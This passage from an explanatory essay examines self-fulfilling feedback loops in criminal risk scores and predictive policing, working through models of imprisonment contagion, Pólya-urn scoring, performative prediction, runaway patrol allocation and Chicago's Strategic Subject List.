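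The model also treats c as a constant, which can't be right at high values of x. Where most people already have records, further punishment gives few people a first record, so growth would slow well before x reached 100 per cent. Models of infectious disease include this kind of limit.

### Imprisonment as a contagion

*The contagious nature of imprisonment* (Lum, Swarup and colleagues, 2014) adapts a model that epidemiologists use for diseases people can catch repeatedly. The "disease" here is being in prison. Prisoners can pass it on to relatives and close friends during their sentence. After release they are no longer infectious, but they can catch it again from someone else.

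If p is the chance of passing it on to a particular person in one month, the chance of doing so at some point in a sentence of s months is

1 − (1 − p)^s

Lum and colleagues set the chance that a man's imprisonment leads to his brother's at 3 per cent for each month of the sentence. The chance over the whole sentence is then about 35 per cent for 14 months and 40 per cent for 17 months.

The average prison term for drug possession in the United States was 14 months for white prisoners and 17 months for Black prisoners. Lum and colleagues asked whether this three-month difference could explain why the imprisonment rate in 2011 was more than six times higher for Black Americans than for white Americans.

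Researchers simulated a town of 8,856 people with 61,376 family and friendship ties, using official statistics for details such as lifespan and number of children. They ran the simulation 250 times with the sentence lengths of white prisoners and 250 times with those of Black prisoners. Every run used the same town and the same monthly chances of imprisonment spreading from one person to another, and began with about 1 per cent of people in prison.

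In Lum and colleagues' simulation, about 0.7 per cent of the population was in prison after 50 years with white sentence lengths, and nearly 3 per cent with Black sentence lengths. The rates eventually levelled off at around 1 and 7 per cent. When the researchers removed transmission and gave everyone the same chance of going to prison, the gap was only about 20 per cent. We would expect that gap if longer sentences only keep people inside for longer, since the ratio of the sentence lengths, 17 ÷ 14, is about 1.2.

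The large difference arises because the two sentence lengths fall on either side of a threshold. In a simplified version of the model, each prisoner causes an average of 0.0612 new imprisonments a month. Over 14 months that comes to 0.86 new prisoners for each current one, so imprisonment slowly dies out. Over 17 months it comes to 1.04, so imprisonment spreads until it reaches a steady level of about 3.9 per cent. The threshold is 1 ÷ 0.0612, or 16.3 months. Easton and Weston's model has the same kind of threshold, but its loop grows without limit if its strength reaches 1, whereas the contagion stops growing when prisoners have fewer people left to infect.

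### Does the contagion model fit the evidence?

Lum and colleagues argue that contagion is a plausible explanation because their simulation resembles real data in ways they did not build into it, though they write, "We do not claim that incarceration is contagious". For instance, people who have been to prison more often are more likely to return, both in the simulation and in California. The version without transmission did not reproduce this pattern.

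That comparison was a weak test of transmission, because the version without it gave everyone the same chance of going to prison. In reality, some people are much more likely to offend than others, and a person who has been to prison five times is probably one of them. A model with these differences but no transmission could also produce the pattern.

Lum and colleagues also started a simulation at California's imprisonment rates in the mid-1980s, about 1 per cent for Black residents and 0.15 per cent for white residents. By 2010, the simulated rates had reached 2.13 and 0.33 per cent, close to the real rates of 2.18 and 0.277 per cent. But most of the racial gap was there from the beginning, when the Black rate was 6.7 times the white rate. By the end, that ratio was 6.5 in the simulation and 7.9 in California. Over this period, the simulation reproduced the growth of imprisonment but not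 the widening of the ratio that it was meant to explain.

The most serious problem is the chance of transmission, which Lum and colleagues took from Dallaire's *Incarcerated Mothers and Fathers* (2007). That study used 6,146 inmates' own reports of which family members had been incarcerated, and about 35 per cent of the men reported that a brother had been. The model treats this as the chance that a man's 14-month sentence sends his brother to prison. But two brothers may both be in prison because they grew up in the same household, committed a crime together or attracted the attention of the same police officers. Drug Policy Facts' *Parents in Prison* gives a similar figure of 34 per cent for brothers of parents in state prison, and it doesn't show who was incarcerated first either.

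Whether the father or the son went to prison first matters a good deal. About 15 per cent of the men reported that their father had been incarcerated. The model uses this figure as the chance that a son's sentence puts his father in prison, although in most of these families the father presumably went first.

The survey also counts some families twice. If two brothers are both in prison, each reports the other, but at most one can have caused the other's imprisonment. So even if contagion explained every case, the chance of transmission would be about half the estimate. Halving it raises the critical sentence length from 16 months to about 33. Sentences of 14 and 17 months are both far below that, so in the simplified model imprisonment would die out in both populations.

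Lum and colleagues had no survey figure for friends, so they treated close friends as siblings. Brothers have by far the highest chance of transmission in the model, so this assumption strongly affects the results.

The model's timing is also doubtful because it assumes that prisoners affect others only while they are in prison. The researchers consider this unrealistic, and Mertz's Danish study found that crime partners offended more after a prisoner's release. The model also can't represent a prison sentence that makes relatives or friends less likely to offend, because a chance of transmission can't be below zero.

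The model is more useful as a warning about thresholds than as an estimate. If the links are strong enough to bring a community close to the threshold, a small difference in treatment can have a very large effect, which a reform may take a long time to undo. Virginia Tech's *“Color-blind” sentencing alone can’t cure racial bias in U.S. criminal justice system* (2017) describes a later simulation by the same group, in which courts began giving everyone the same sentence for the same crime. Four decades later, the Black imprisonment rate was still 2.5 times the white rate. The rates evened out in less than ten years when the reform also equalized the sentences of people already in prison and limited repeated exposure to incarceration. These figures depend on whether imprisonment spreads the way the model assumes.

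### Repeated scoring as an urn

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, modelled what happens when officials score the same person's risk repeatedly, at bail, at sentencing, in prison and on parole. Lum and colleagues' model contains no risk scores. Laufer assumed that each high-risk label makes another one more likely, for example because detention makes people lose their jobs or adds a conviction to their record.

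The mathematics comes from an old puzzle called Pólya's urn. An urn holds one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and then draws again. In Laufer's version, a person is labelled high-risk if the ball is blue and low-risk if it is red.

Suppose Ben and Carl are identical, and each starts with a 1 in 2 chance of a high-risk label. By chance, Ben gets the label and Carl doesn't. Ben's urn now has two blue balls and one red, so his chance of a high-risk label at the next assessment is 2 in 3, while Carl's is 1 in 3. If the same thing happens again, Ben's chance rises to 3 in 4 and Carl's falls to 1 in 4. Ben is then three times as likely as Carl to get a high-risk label, although they differ only in luck.

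The same steps follow from a formula. If pᵢ is the chance of a high-risk label at assessment i, and Xᵢ₋₁ is 1 if the previous label was high-risk and 0 if it was low-risk, then

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)

For Ben's second assessment, this gives ½ × ⅔ + 1 × ⅓ = ⅔. Each label counts for less than the one before. The first moves a person's chance by 17 points, and the tenth can move it by at most about 8. Ben's early luck therefore counts for more than anything that happens later, and his chance eventually settles close to a fixed value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one ball per draw, every final value between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

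The result depends heavily on how much each label affects the next, which Laufer varied by changing the number of balls added. The table shows the outcomes for people who all start with a 50 per cent chance. Its last two columns come from a theorem Laufer cites on the long-run mix of balls in such urns.

| Balls added each time | Chance after one high-risk label | End between 30% and 70% | End below 10% or above 90% |
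|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 93% of people | almost none |
| 1 | 67% | 40% of people | 20% of people |
| 10 | 92% | 7% of people | 81% of people |

### Why a single validation test misses the effect

Officials usually ask for a validation study before adopting a tool. Researchers score a group of people once, then check after a year or two whether those with high scores had more new arrests than those with low scores.

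Imagine 300 people like Ben and Carl after two assessments. On average, 100 of them now have a 75 per cent chance, 100 have a 50 per cent chance and 100 have a 25 per cent chance. Laufer treats this chance as a measure of real risk, so suppose that people are arrested again at these rates. A validation study that started at this point would find three times as many arrests in the highest group as in the lowest, and conclude that the tool was accurate. The study would be right about the differences between the groups, but the earlier labels created those differences, since all 300 people were the same before the first assessment.

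Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, a longer version of the work, showed that the average chance in the urn model never changes, because lucky people's chances fall by as much as unlucky people's rise. If one racial group starts with an average of 60 per cent and another with 40 per cent, those averages stay the same. The model can therefore make identical people's chances diverge without widening an existing gap between groups.

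The gap between groups grows if the tool adds a little to one group's risk at every assessment. Laufer gives the example of a weight of 0.01 that depends on race, which a tool could infer from features such as family criminal history. He showed that Black defendants' risk would eventually approach 100 per cent and white defendants' risk would approach 0.

The groups separate very slowly. On average, each assessment closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to 100 or to 0. Starting from 50 per cent, the groups are 1 point apart after one assessment and about 10 points apart after ten. After a hundred they would be 63 points apart, but hardly anyone goes through a hundred assessments. Ten points is still a considerable gap, and a validation study could easily miss the 1-point difference that produces it. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting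 a 1-point difference between two rates near 50 per cent. One validation study of the LSI-R and COMPAS that Laufer cites, by Fass and colleagues, had 975 people in total.

### How strong is the effect of one label?

Laufer calls his simulations purely theoretical, and the size of the effect is an open question. He also looked for evidence in 6,215 convictions in Philadelphia from 2011. He compared people with similar criminal records and charges but different sentences, and added up any further sentences they received until two years after their minimum term ended. Each additional day of the original sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of later sentences. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug-dealing offence, the figure was 0.094.

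If the association were causal, the later sentences would lead to further sentences in turn, and the total would come to

1 + 0.129 + 0.129² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.129) ≈ 1.15 days

for every extra day. That is some way from running away. It also assumes that later sentences have the same effect as the original, and that days in the original maximum sentence are comparable to days in later minimum ones.

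Laufer acknowledges that the association may not be causal, because judges see things that are missing from court summaries, such as juvenile records, and may give longer sentences to people who are more likely to reoffend anyway. The association also became smaller and less certain when he followed people for longer than two years. Studies that use randomly assigned judges or cutoffs can better isolate the effect of prison, and most find that prison after conviction makes little difference to reoffending.

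The urn model also leaves out reasons why risk falls over time. People commit fewer crimes as they get older, and some tools ignore old events. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used at bail hearings, gives more weight to missed court dates from the past two years. Every ball in the urn stays for good, while Easton and Weston's model has the opposite weakness of dropping a fifth of the past each year. Real criminal records are somewhere in between.

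Not every high-risk label raises the chance of another. In Virginia, people who got more custody because of their scores later had fewer new felony charges. To model that case, we would add a ball of the *other* colour to the urn after each draw. One high-risk label would then reduce Ben's chance of another from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3, and over many assessments everyone's chance would drift back towards 50 per cent, whatever the early draws. As with c, whether small differences grow depends on the sign of the effect.

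### Treatment places in a simulated Baltimore

Risk scores can also decide who gets help. Courts often put people on probation and offer some of them drug counselling, mental health care or help finding work, but these programs usually have too few places. *The Dynamic and Endogenous Behavior of Re-Offense Risk* (Zhang, Shi and Ward, 2026) simulates different ways of allocating those places when one person's crimes make others more likely to offend.

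In the model, a person's rate of offending depends on fixed characteristics such as sex, on age and number of past offences, on whether the person is in treatment, and on how much crime other people on probation in the same community commit. Each offence adds to the person's record and to the community's rate, so treating one person also slightly lowers the others' rate of offending.

Zhang and colleagues took most of these effects from Sirakaya's earlier statistical model of reoffending. To add the effect of past offences, they used the records of 9,374 Americans who began probation between 1986 and 1989, 38 per cent of whom were arrested again during the period covered. Each past offence raised a person's rate of offending by about 21 per cent. The simulated community is Baltimore, with 80 treatment places and a new person starting probation every five days on average. Treatment cuts the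 chance of an offence over two years by a quarter for someone of average risk.

They compared treating nobody with three ways of filling the treatment places: starting with the people at highest risk, starting with those at lowest risk, or starting with the youngest and choosing the lowest-risk people within each age. For about the first eight years, starting with the highest-risk people prevented the most crime, because they were likely to commit more crime without treatment.

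In the long run, the best policy depended on how often an offence led to incarceration. If this was rare, people stayed in the community and built up records, so it could be better to treat low-risk people before that happened. If it was common, people who offended soon left the community, so it was better to treat high-risk people and prevent imminent crimes. With an average follow-up of one year after probation, treating high-risk people became the better policy once about 1 per cent of offences led to incarceration. With a follow-up of 2,000 days, the threshold was about 6 per cent.

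The table shows the long-run reduction in offences compared with no treatment, per 100 people over 100 days. The follow-up here averages 1,000 days.

| Who gets treatment first | 2.4% of offences lead to incarceration | 8.4% of offences lead to incarceration |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest, then lowest risk | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Highest risk | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Lowest risk | 2.0 | No clear effect |

At 2.4 per cent, starting with the youngest is clearly best, and the other two policies are about equal. This supports intervening before people build up a record, but it gives less support to treating low-risk people of any age first.

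Zhang and colleagues tried making treatment far more effective for low-risk people, so that it cut their chance of offending from 18 to 3 per cent, while barely helping high-risk people. Treating low-risk people first still did no better, and sometimes did worse. This is partly because they measured success by the number of offences per person. Low-risk people who stay out of trouble complete the programme and are no longer counted, so the people who remain are riskier on average and the number of offences per person rises. Successful treatment can therefore make a policy look worse on this measure.

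In this model, people who go to prison never return, so prison can't harm their families or make anyone more likely to offend after release. This assumption removes the behaviour route and much of the social route. It also favours policies that suit a high rate of incarceration, since locking people up does no later harm in the model.

The estimate of how people on probation affect each other has the same weakness as Lum and colleagues' chance of transmission. The estimate comes from comparing places with different rearrest rates. In a city where police make more arrests, everyone on probation is more likely to be rearrested, and in a statistical model this can look like people influencing each other.

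The model doesn't include friends' records. The closest thing it includes is the community's rate of offending, which is the same for everyone in Baltimore, so it raises or lowers all the scores together and never changes who gets a treatment place. A question about friends could change who gets one, because two people in the same city can give different answers.

The simulation shows that the feedback loop can reduce crime if a high score brings help. If officials used friends' records to choose people for treatment, and treatment made those people and their friends less likely to offend, c would be negative in Easton and Weston's model. Giving the feature more weight would then reduce the number of people with records. Northpointe's distinction between risk scores and "needs" matters because the same answer about friends that could feed a vicious cycle in a bail score could help break one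 in a treatment plan.

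## Can a self-fulfilling prediction be detected?

One decision is enough to make a prediction come true, and the usual accuracy test can't show that this has happened.

Suppose a court scores 100 defendants as high-risk and detains all of them before trial. If the court had released them, 40 would have reoffended. Some lose their jobs or homes because of the detention, and 55 reoffend afterwards. Researchers who validate the tool compare these 55 with perhaps 20 reoffenders in every 100 low-scoring defendants, whom the court released, and conclude that the tool works.

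The tool would have passed even without the harm, since 40 is more than 20, but the harm makes it look more accurate. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5. With high- and low-scoring groups of equal size, the tool's AUC is 0.62 if the court releases everyone and 0.69 if it detains the high-scoring group.

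The count of 55 is compatible with three different effects of detention:

| Would reoffend if released | Reoffend after detention | Effect of detention |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 15 more reoffenders |
| 55 | 55 | None |
| 70 | 55 | 15 fewer reoffenders |

Researchers can observe only the middle column, because a court can't both detain and release the same person. Studies of detention's effect address this by comparing similar people, some detained and some released. A validation study instead compares people with high and low scores, who differ from the start.

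If the tool gave a probability, a calibration test, which checks whether predicted rates match actual ones, could raise a warning. The tool would fail if it predicted that 40 per cent would reoffend and 55 per cent did. But the failure would look like an ordinary underestimate, and developers would probably correct it by raising the prediction to 55 per cent. If they had built the tool from the records of people whom courts had detained, it would have predicted 55 per cent from the start and passed the test. COMPAS scores are ranks, so they have no predicted rate to check.

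The same problem occurs in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC rises.

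A rise in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on how the court treated people before it used the model. If the court used to release everyone and now detains people with high scores, a rise means that detention did harm. If it used to detain everyone and now releases people with low scores, a rise means that release did good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this for the simple case where everyone got the same treatment before the model was in use. Real courts already detain some people and release others, so a change in accuracy is even harder to interpret.

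### Tools that produce the crime they predict

The philosophers Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue in *Making a Murderer* (2024) that risk assessment tools may cause some of the crime they predict. In their invented case, police arrest Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record from a disadvantaged neighbourhood, for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. A tool rates him as high-risk, including for violence, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years in prison. A cellmate blackmails him, and he joins a gang for protection, agreeing to do jobs for it later. Within six months of his release, he kills a man in a robbery that goes wrong. The prediction was correct, but Tyler would never have met the cellmate if he had been given probation.

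Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use the case to show that this could happen, not that it often does. Their evidence that incarceration causes crime comes largely from comparisons between prisoners and similar people who got other sentences. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the judge and cutoff studies, most of which found that prison after conviction had little effect, so Tyler is probably not typical. But the average effect could be near zero even if there are some people like him, because prison may have deterred others.

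A useless feature can also become a good predictor. Suppose courts detain people with blue hair more often, and hair colour is otherwise unrelated to crime. As in the first example, everyone has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending if released and 55 per cent if detained.

| | Share whom courts detain | Share who reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Blue hair | 60% | 49% |
| Other hair | 20% | 43% |

A developer who looked at these records would find that blue hair predicts reoffending. If judges have long been harsher on defendants with criminal friends, that harshness could likewise be part of why friends' records predict reoffending, though they probably also predict crime for other reasons.

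Khosrowi and van Basshuysen suggest comparing people who got the same treatment. Among detained people, 55 per cent reoffend whatever their hair colour, so the false signal disappears. They acknowledge that this method is crude. It can fail if judges also respond to signs of danger that are missing from the data. Courts would then detain some people for their hair and others because they seemed dangerous. The detained people with blue hair would be less dangerous than the rest, so blue hair would seem to predict less crime.

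Khosrowi and van Basshuysen mainly call for what they term explainability-in-context. Developers should show how a tool interacts with its setting, including where its data came from, how its scores influence judges' decisions and how those decisions affect the outcome it predicts. Ideally, a tool would give a separate prediction for each possible decision, such as a 40 per cent risk of reoffending if the defendant is released and 55 per cent if detained. A judge could then see that detention would make reoffending more likely, and a defence lawyer could use the difference to challenge the decision. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no tool that did this. The company behind COMPAS had drawn on an earlier score whose creators acknowledged that it ignored any effect of the sentence.

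This demand could keep useful tools out of court because it is hard to meet. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they don't want a moratorium. Judges' own hunches can be self-fulfilling too, and are harder to examine than a tool. This is fair, but predicting the outcome of each possible decision requires reliable estimates of how detention affects different kinds of defendant, and these are hard to get. A tool that gave wrong estimates could mislead a judge more than one that gave none.

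### Retraining on data that the tool has changed

Developers often update a predictive model by retraining it on newer data. Standard theory assumes that the model doesn't affect those data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory for models that do. They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on a model with weights θ. Retraining finds the model that best fits D(θ), and officials then use the new model, which changes the data again. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

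Here is a version of their simplest example. Half of all defendants have friends with criminal records and half don't. Without a tool, 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second reoffend. Once courts use the tool, each point by which a group's prediction exceeds 50 per cent leads to harsher treatment, which raises the group's reoffending by 0.3 points. Each point below 50 per cent lowers it by 0.3 points. For the group with friends who have records, the results are:

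| Version of the tool | Predicted to reoffend | Actually reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 63% |
| Second | 63% | 63.9% |
| Third | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The stable prediction is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 14.3 percentage points above 50 per cent. Each retraining shrinks the gap between the current prediction and the stable one to 0.3 of its previous size.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

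ε < γ ÷ β

- ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount.
- γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards on either side of the best fit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change.

Retraining settles if people's outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model and there is a clear best fit. Perdomo and colleagues gave examples in which one of these conditions fails and retraining never settles.

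A stable model, meaning one whose predictions match the outcomes it helped to produce, can still be harmful. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts that 64.3 per cent will reoffend and 64.3 per cent do. Without the tool, 60 per cent would have reoffended.

There can also be more than one stable model. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 defendants would reoffend if released and 55 if detained. Suppose the court detains anyone whose predicted chance of reoffending is at least 50 per cent. If the tool predicts 40 per cent, the court releases them and 40 reoffend. If it predicts 55 per cent, the court detains them and 55 reoffend. Both models are stable and equally well calibrated, so an accuracy test gives no reason to prefer the first, which leads to 15 fewer reoffenders. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the hard cutoff makes outcomes jump when the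 prediction changes slightly. With many defendants spread over a range of scores, a small change in the tool would move only a few of them across the cutoff, so the data would change more smoothly.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own effects are included. In the example about friends' records, the optimal model predicts that 75 per cent of people whose friends have records will reoffend, and 67.5 per cent do. Its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, because outcomes are easier to predict in groups whose reoffending rates are further from 50 per cent. A developer who cared only about error would therefore have a reason to push the groups' reoffending rates further apart.

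Later work has mostly studied when retraining settles on a stable model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that this happens in more cases if developers also use data from earlier rounds. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), restates the original limit that stability isn't guaranteed if any one of the conditions fails.

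*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) weakens the requirement that the model's influence be small. Hardt assumes that outcomes partly depend on something the model doesn't affect, which he calls a stable signal. If developers add a large enough penalty for extreme predictions, retraining converges even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. The predictions it converges to can still be harmful.

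Hardt also showed that two successive retrainings can reveal how strong the feedback is. In the example about friends' records, the prediction rose by 3 points, from 60 to 63 per cent, and then by 0.9 points, to 63.9. The strength of the feedback is therefore 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3. The first prediction was 10 points above 50 per cent, so feedback added 0.3 × 10 = 3 points to the second. Subtracting those 3 points from 63 gives the original rate of 60 per cent. Developers could detect the loop this way without observing what happens when the tool isn't used.

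The method requires the strength of the feedback and the underlying rate to stay constant between rounds. That may be a reasonable assumption for a website that retrains its model every day. But developers of a reoffending tool have to wait a year or more to learn who reoffended, and policing, laws and the job market can change in the meantime. Any of these changes would be hard to tell apart from feedback.

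### When only the records change

In the examples so far, the tool leads to more reoffending. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling if crime stays the same but police record more of it. Most of the research on this concerns software that predicts where crime will happen.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by the company PredPol on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two mostly poor, non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac also estimated actual drug use, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's, and found that it was spread fairly evenly across the city.

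They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would mostly have sent police to places that already had many recorded drug crimes, and Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. In a second simulation, they assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places then kept growing.

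The simulation shows how a loop could work, but not that one happened. The Markup (2021) noted that the simulation used no predictions that police had acted on. The 20 per cent was an assumption. The estimates are also based on the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live, according to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's summary of the study. PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it doesn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The problem depends on the kind of crime in the data, and should be smaller for car theft, which victims usually report.

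*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simpler model, in which one officer patrols two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with probability equal to its share of past recorded crime, and records any crime found there. The model works like Laufer's urn, except that the officer adds a ball only after finding a crime.

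Suppose a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in area A and 11 per cent of the time in area B. Ensign and colleagues proved that an officer assigned according to recorded crime eventually spends all the time in B. To see why, suppose a city divides 100 patrols a week in proportion to the previous week's recorded crime. In the first week it sends 50 to each area, and they find 5 crimes in A and 5.5 in B. B therefore gets 52 patrols in the second week and 55 in the third. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10 per cent each week, so B gets 72 of the 100 after ten weeks and 99 after fifty. Ensign and colleagues' model uses the whole record instead of the latest week, so the shift is slower, but the officer still ends up always in B.

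Recorded crime in the two areas diverges because it equals the true rate multiplied by the number of patrols, and the number of patrols changes in response to recorded crime. The true rates stay at 10 and 11 per cent, but police eventually record 11 crimes a week in B and none in A. If the two areas had equal crime rates, early luck would determine how patrols are divided in the long run.

Residents' crime reports reduce the distortion because they don't depend on where the officer is, but Ensign and colleagues showed that they don't remove it. By their formula, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, B gets 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of the 52.4 per cent that its crime rate justifies. If crime were twice as common in B as in A, B would get 73 per cent of patrols instead of 67. These results assume that residents of both areas are equally likely to report a crime, whatever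 the police do.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some of the crimes police discover. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area and 10 per cent to another, analysts would drop 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols find in the first area and 10 per cent in the second. With equal crime rates, the two areas then add the same number of crimes to the data, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Analysts keep all the crimes that residents report. In simulations with the PredPol algorithm and Oakland data, the correction brought predictions close to the true shares of crime.

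A similar correction for risk scores would give less weight to arrests made while police or probation officers were watching the person closely. It would require a record of how closely they watched each person. It would be the wrong correction for the behaviour route, where the extra crimes are real.

### Different kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by which part of the process the decision changes. The examples here apply its five types to risk scores.

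| Type | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who gets a score next time | Police stop people with high scores more often, so more of them face another bail hearing |
| Individual | What the person is really like | Tyler joins a gang in prison |
| Feature | Recorded information about the person | A spell in jail adds points to the next score |
| Model | Which cases developers have data on | Developers can't see what detained people would have done if released |
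| Outcome | The event that the tool predicts | Someone loses a job through detention and then steals |

An outcome effect becomes a loop only if developers reuse the result, for instance to retrain the tool. Several types of effect can occur together, as when detention leads to both a theft and a longer record.

The behaviour route covers the individual and outcome types. The policing models belong to the model type, because police record crime only where they look. The social route doesn't fit neatly, because the classification is based on how a decision affects the person it is about. If Ben goes to jail, his friends' answers to a COMPAS question change, which is like a feature loop except that the decision was about Ben.

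People can also react to a tool on purpose. A defendant who learns that having arrested friends raises the score could claim to have none, which changes the feature but not the risk, or stop seeing those friends, which might change both. Pagan and colleagues call these reactions adversarial, even when the person really improves.

Feedback loops can amplify a difference (reinforcing loops) or reduce it (balancing loops). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that estimates which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. Patients with high scores get extra care, which prevents some of the returns and makes the prediction self-defeating.

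A reoffending score could do the same if people with high scores got help. Suppose 100 people on probation score high and get drug counselling, and 25 reoffend instead of 40. A validation study would find that they reoffended only slightly more often than people with low scores, of whom 20 in 100 reoffended, and officials might drop the tool because it seemed inaccurate. If they retrained it instead, it would predict a 25 per cent risk for the people who got counselling. If the cutoff for counselling were 30 per cent, these people would lose their places, 40 would reoffend, and the next version would send them back to counselling. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining switches back and forth forever.

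### Evidence that would reveal a loop

To find a loop, researchers need to know what would have happened with a different score. Eric Loomis's trial judge said his sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS results. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should also have asked whether it would have been the same if the scores had been low. Researchers can answer that question for groups of defendants, but nobody can answer it for a single defendant.

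**Random variation.** Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving people predictions at random and comparing the outcomes, as in a drug trial. Their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ 2d²

where s is the sum of the two reoffending rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 40 and 55 per cent, N is about 85. A study that size has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and an 80 per cent chance requires about 170 people in each group.

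That calculation assumes that a high score always leads to detention. If a high score raised the chance of detention by only 20 percentage points, reoffending would rise by 3 points instead of 15, and researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group. If detention rose by 6 points, as custody did at Virginia's cutoff, they would need about 47,000. A small trial that finds no loop is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Even a large trial could miss a loop that harmed some people and helped equally many others.

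Random scores would also be unethical in a real court, because some defendants would lose their freedom by chance. Randomizing which judges see the real scores would be more acceptable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial in employment services, which randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. If judges did the same, the scores could do little to make themselves come true, however accurate they were. Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool is less reliable because, as Liu and colleagues note, tools are often introduced alongside other reforms.

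Score cutoffs can help detect a self-fulfilling prediction without random assignment. If a tool's scores don't affect reoffending, the rate should rise smoothly with the score, without a jump at the cutoff. Suppose 38 per cent of people who score 6 reoffend, and 40 per cent of those who score 7. We would expect about 42 per cent at a score of 8. If the court treats people more harshly from 8 upwards and 45 per cent of those who score 8 reoffend, the extra 3 percentage points are probably due to the harsher treatment. In Virginia, reoffending dropped at the cutoff instead. Courts that use cutoffs already have most of the data for this test.

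**Outcomes that police do not record.** Neither method alone can separate more crime from more recorded crime. For that, researchers need a second measure, such as confidential surveys in which people report their own offences, like those the boys in Pittsburgh answered. These possible results assume that researchers count only time at liberty:

| Arrests just above the cutoff | Self-reported offences | Likely explanation |
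|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Harsher treatment caused crime |
| Higher | No different | Police watched more closely |
| Lower | Lower | The treatment reformed, deterred or helped people |

People may hide offences in surveys, but this distorts the comparison only if people on one side of the cutoff hide more than those on the other. Someone on strict supervision might well be more afraid to admit a crime.

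Researchers could also take people who scored just above and just below a cutoff and compare their scores the next time a court scores them. If those who had been above it had higher second scores, that would be direct evidence of a loop, whichever route was responsible. To test the narrow loop through friends' records, researchers would also have to follow the friends and check whether harsher treatment of one person led that person's friends to report more friends with records.

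## Has the loop been seen in systems that police and courts have used?

The best-documented systems that score people by whom they know or where they live belong to police forces, not courts. Police are well placed to start a loop through the recording route because they act on the scores and also collect much of the data used to produce the next ones. Most of these systems are documented only in journalists' reports, court papers and official inquiries, but one was evaluated with a comparison group.

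### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered most at risk from gun violence. The first version of the score behind this list predicted a person's chance of being killed, not of killing someone, and used only the person's connections. It counted homicide victims who had previously been arrested with the person, and victims who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. It covered the past five years and gave recent links more weight.

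Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In seven of the city's 22 districts, they sent officers to find the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, they told officers to approach listed people if they noticed them, and in the rest they mixed the two approaches.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the listed people for a year. They compared this group with people who were not on the list but also had at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, sex, race, arrests, earlier contact with police and risk score. The table shows how the two groups differed after further statistical adjustment. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

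| Outcome within a year | Ratio, listed to unlisted | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer filled in a contact card | 1.48 | Yes |
| Any recorded contact with police | 1.39 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |

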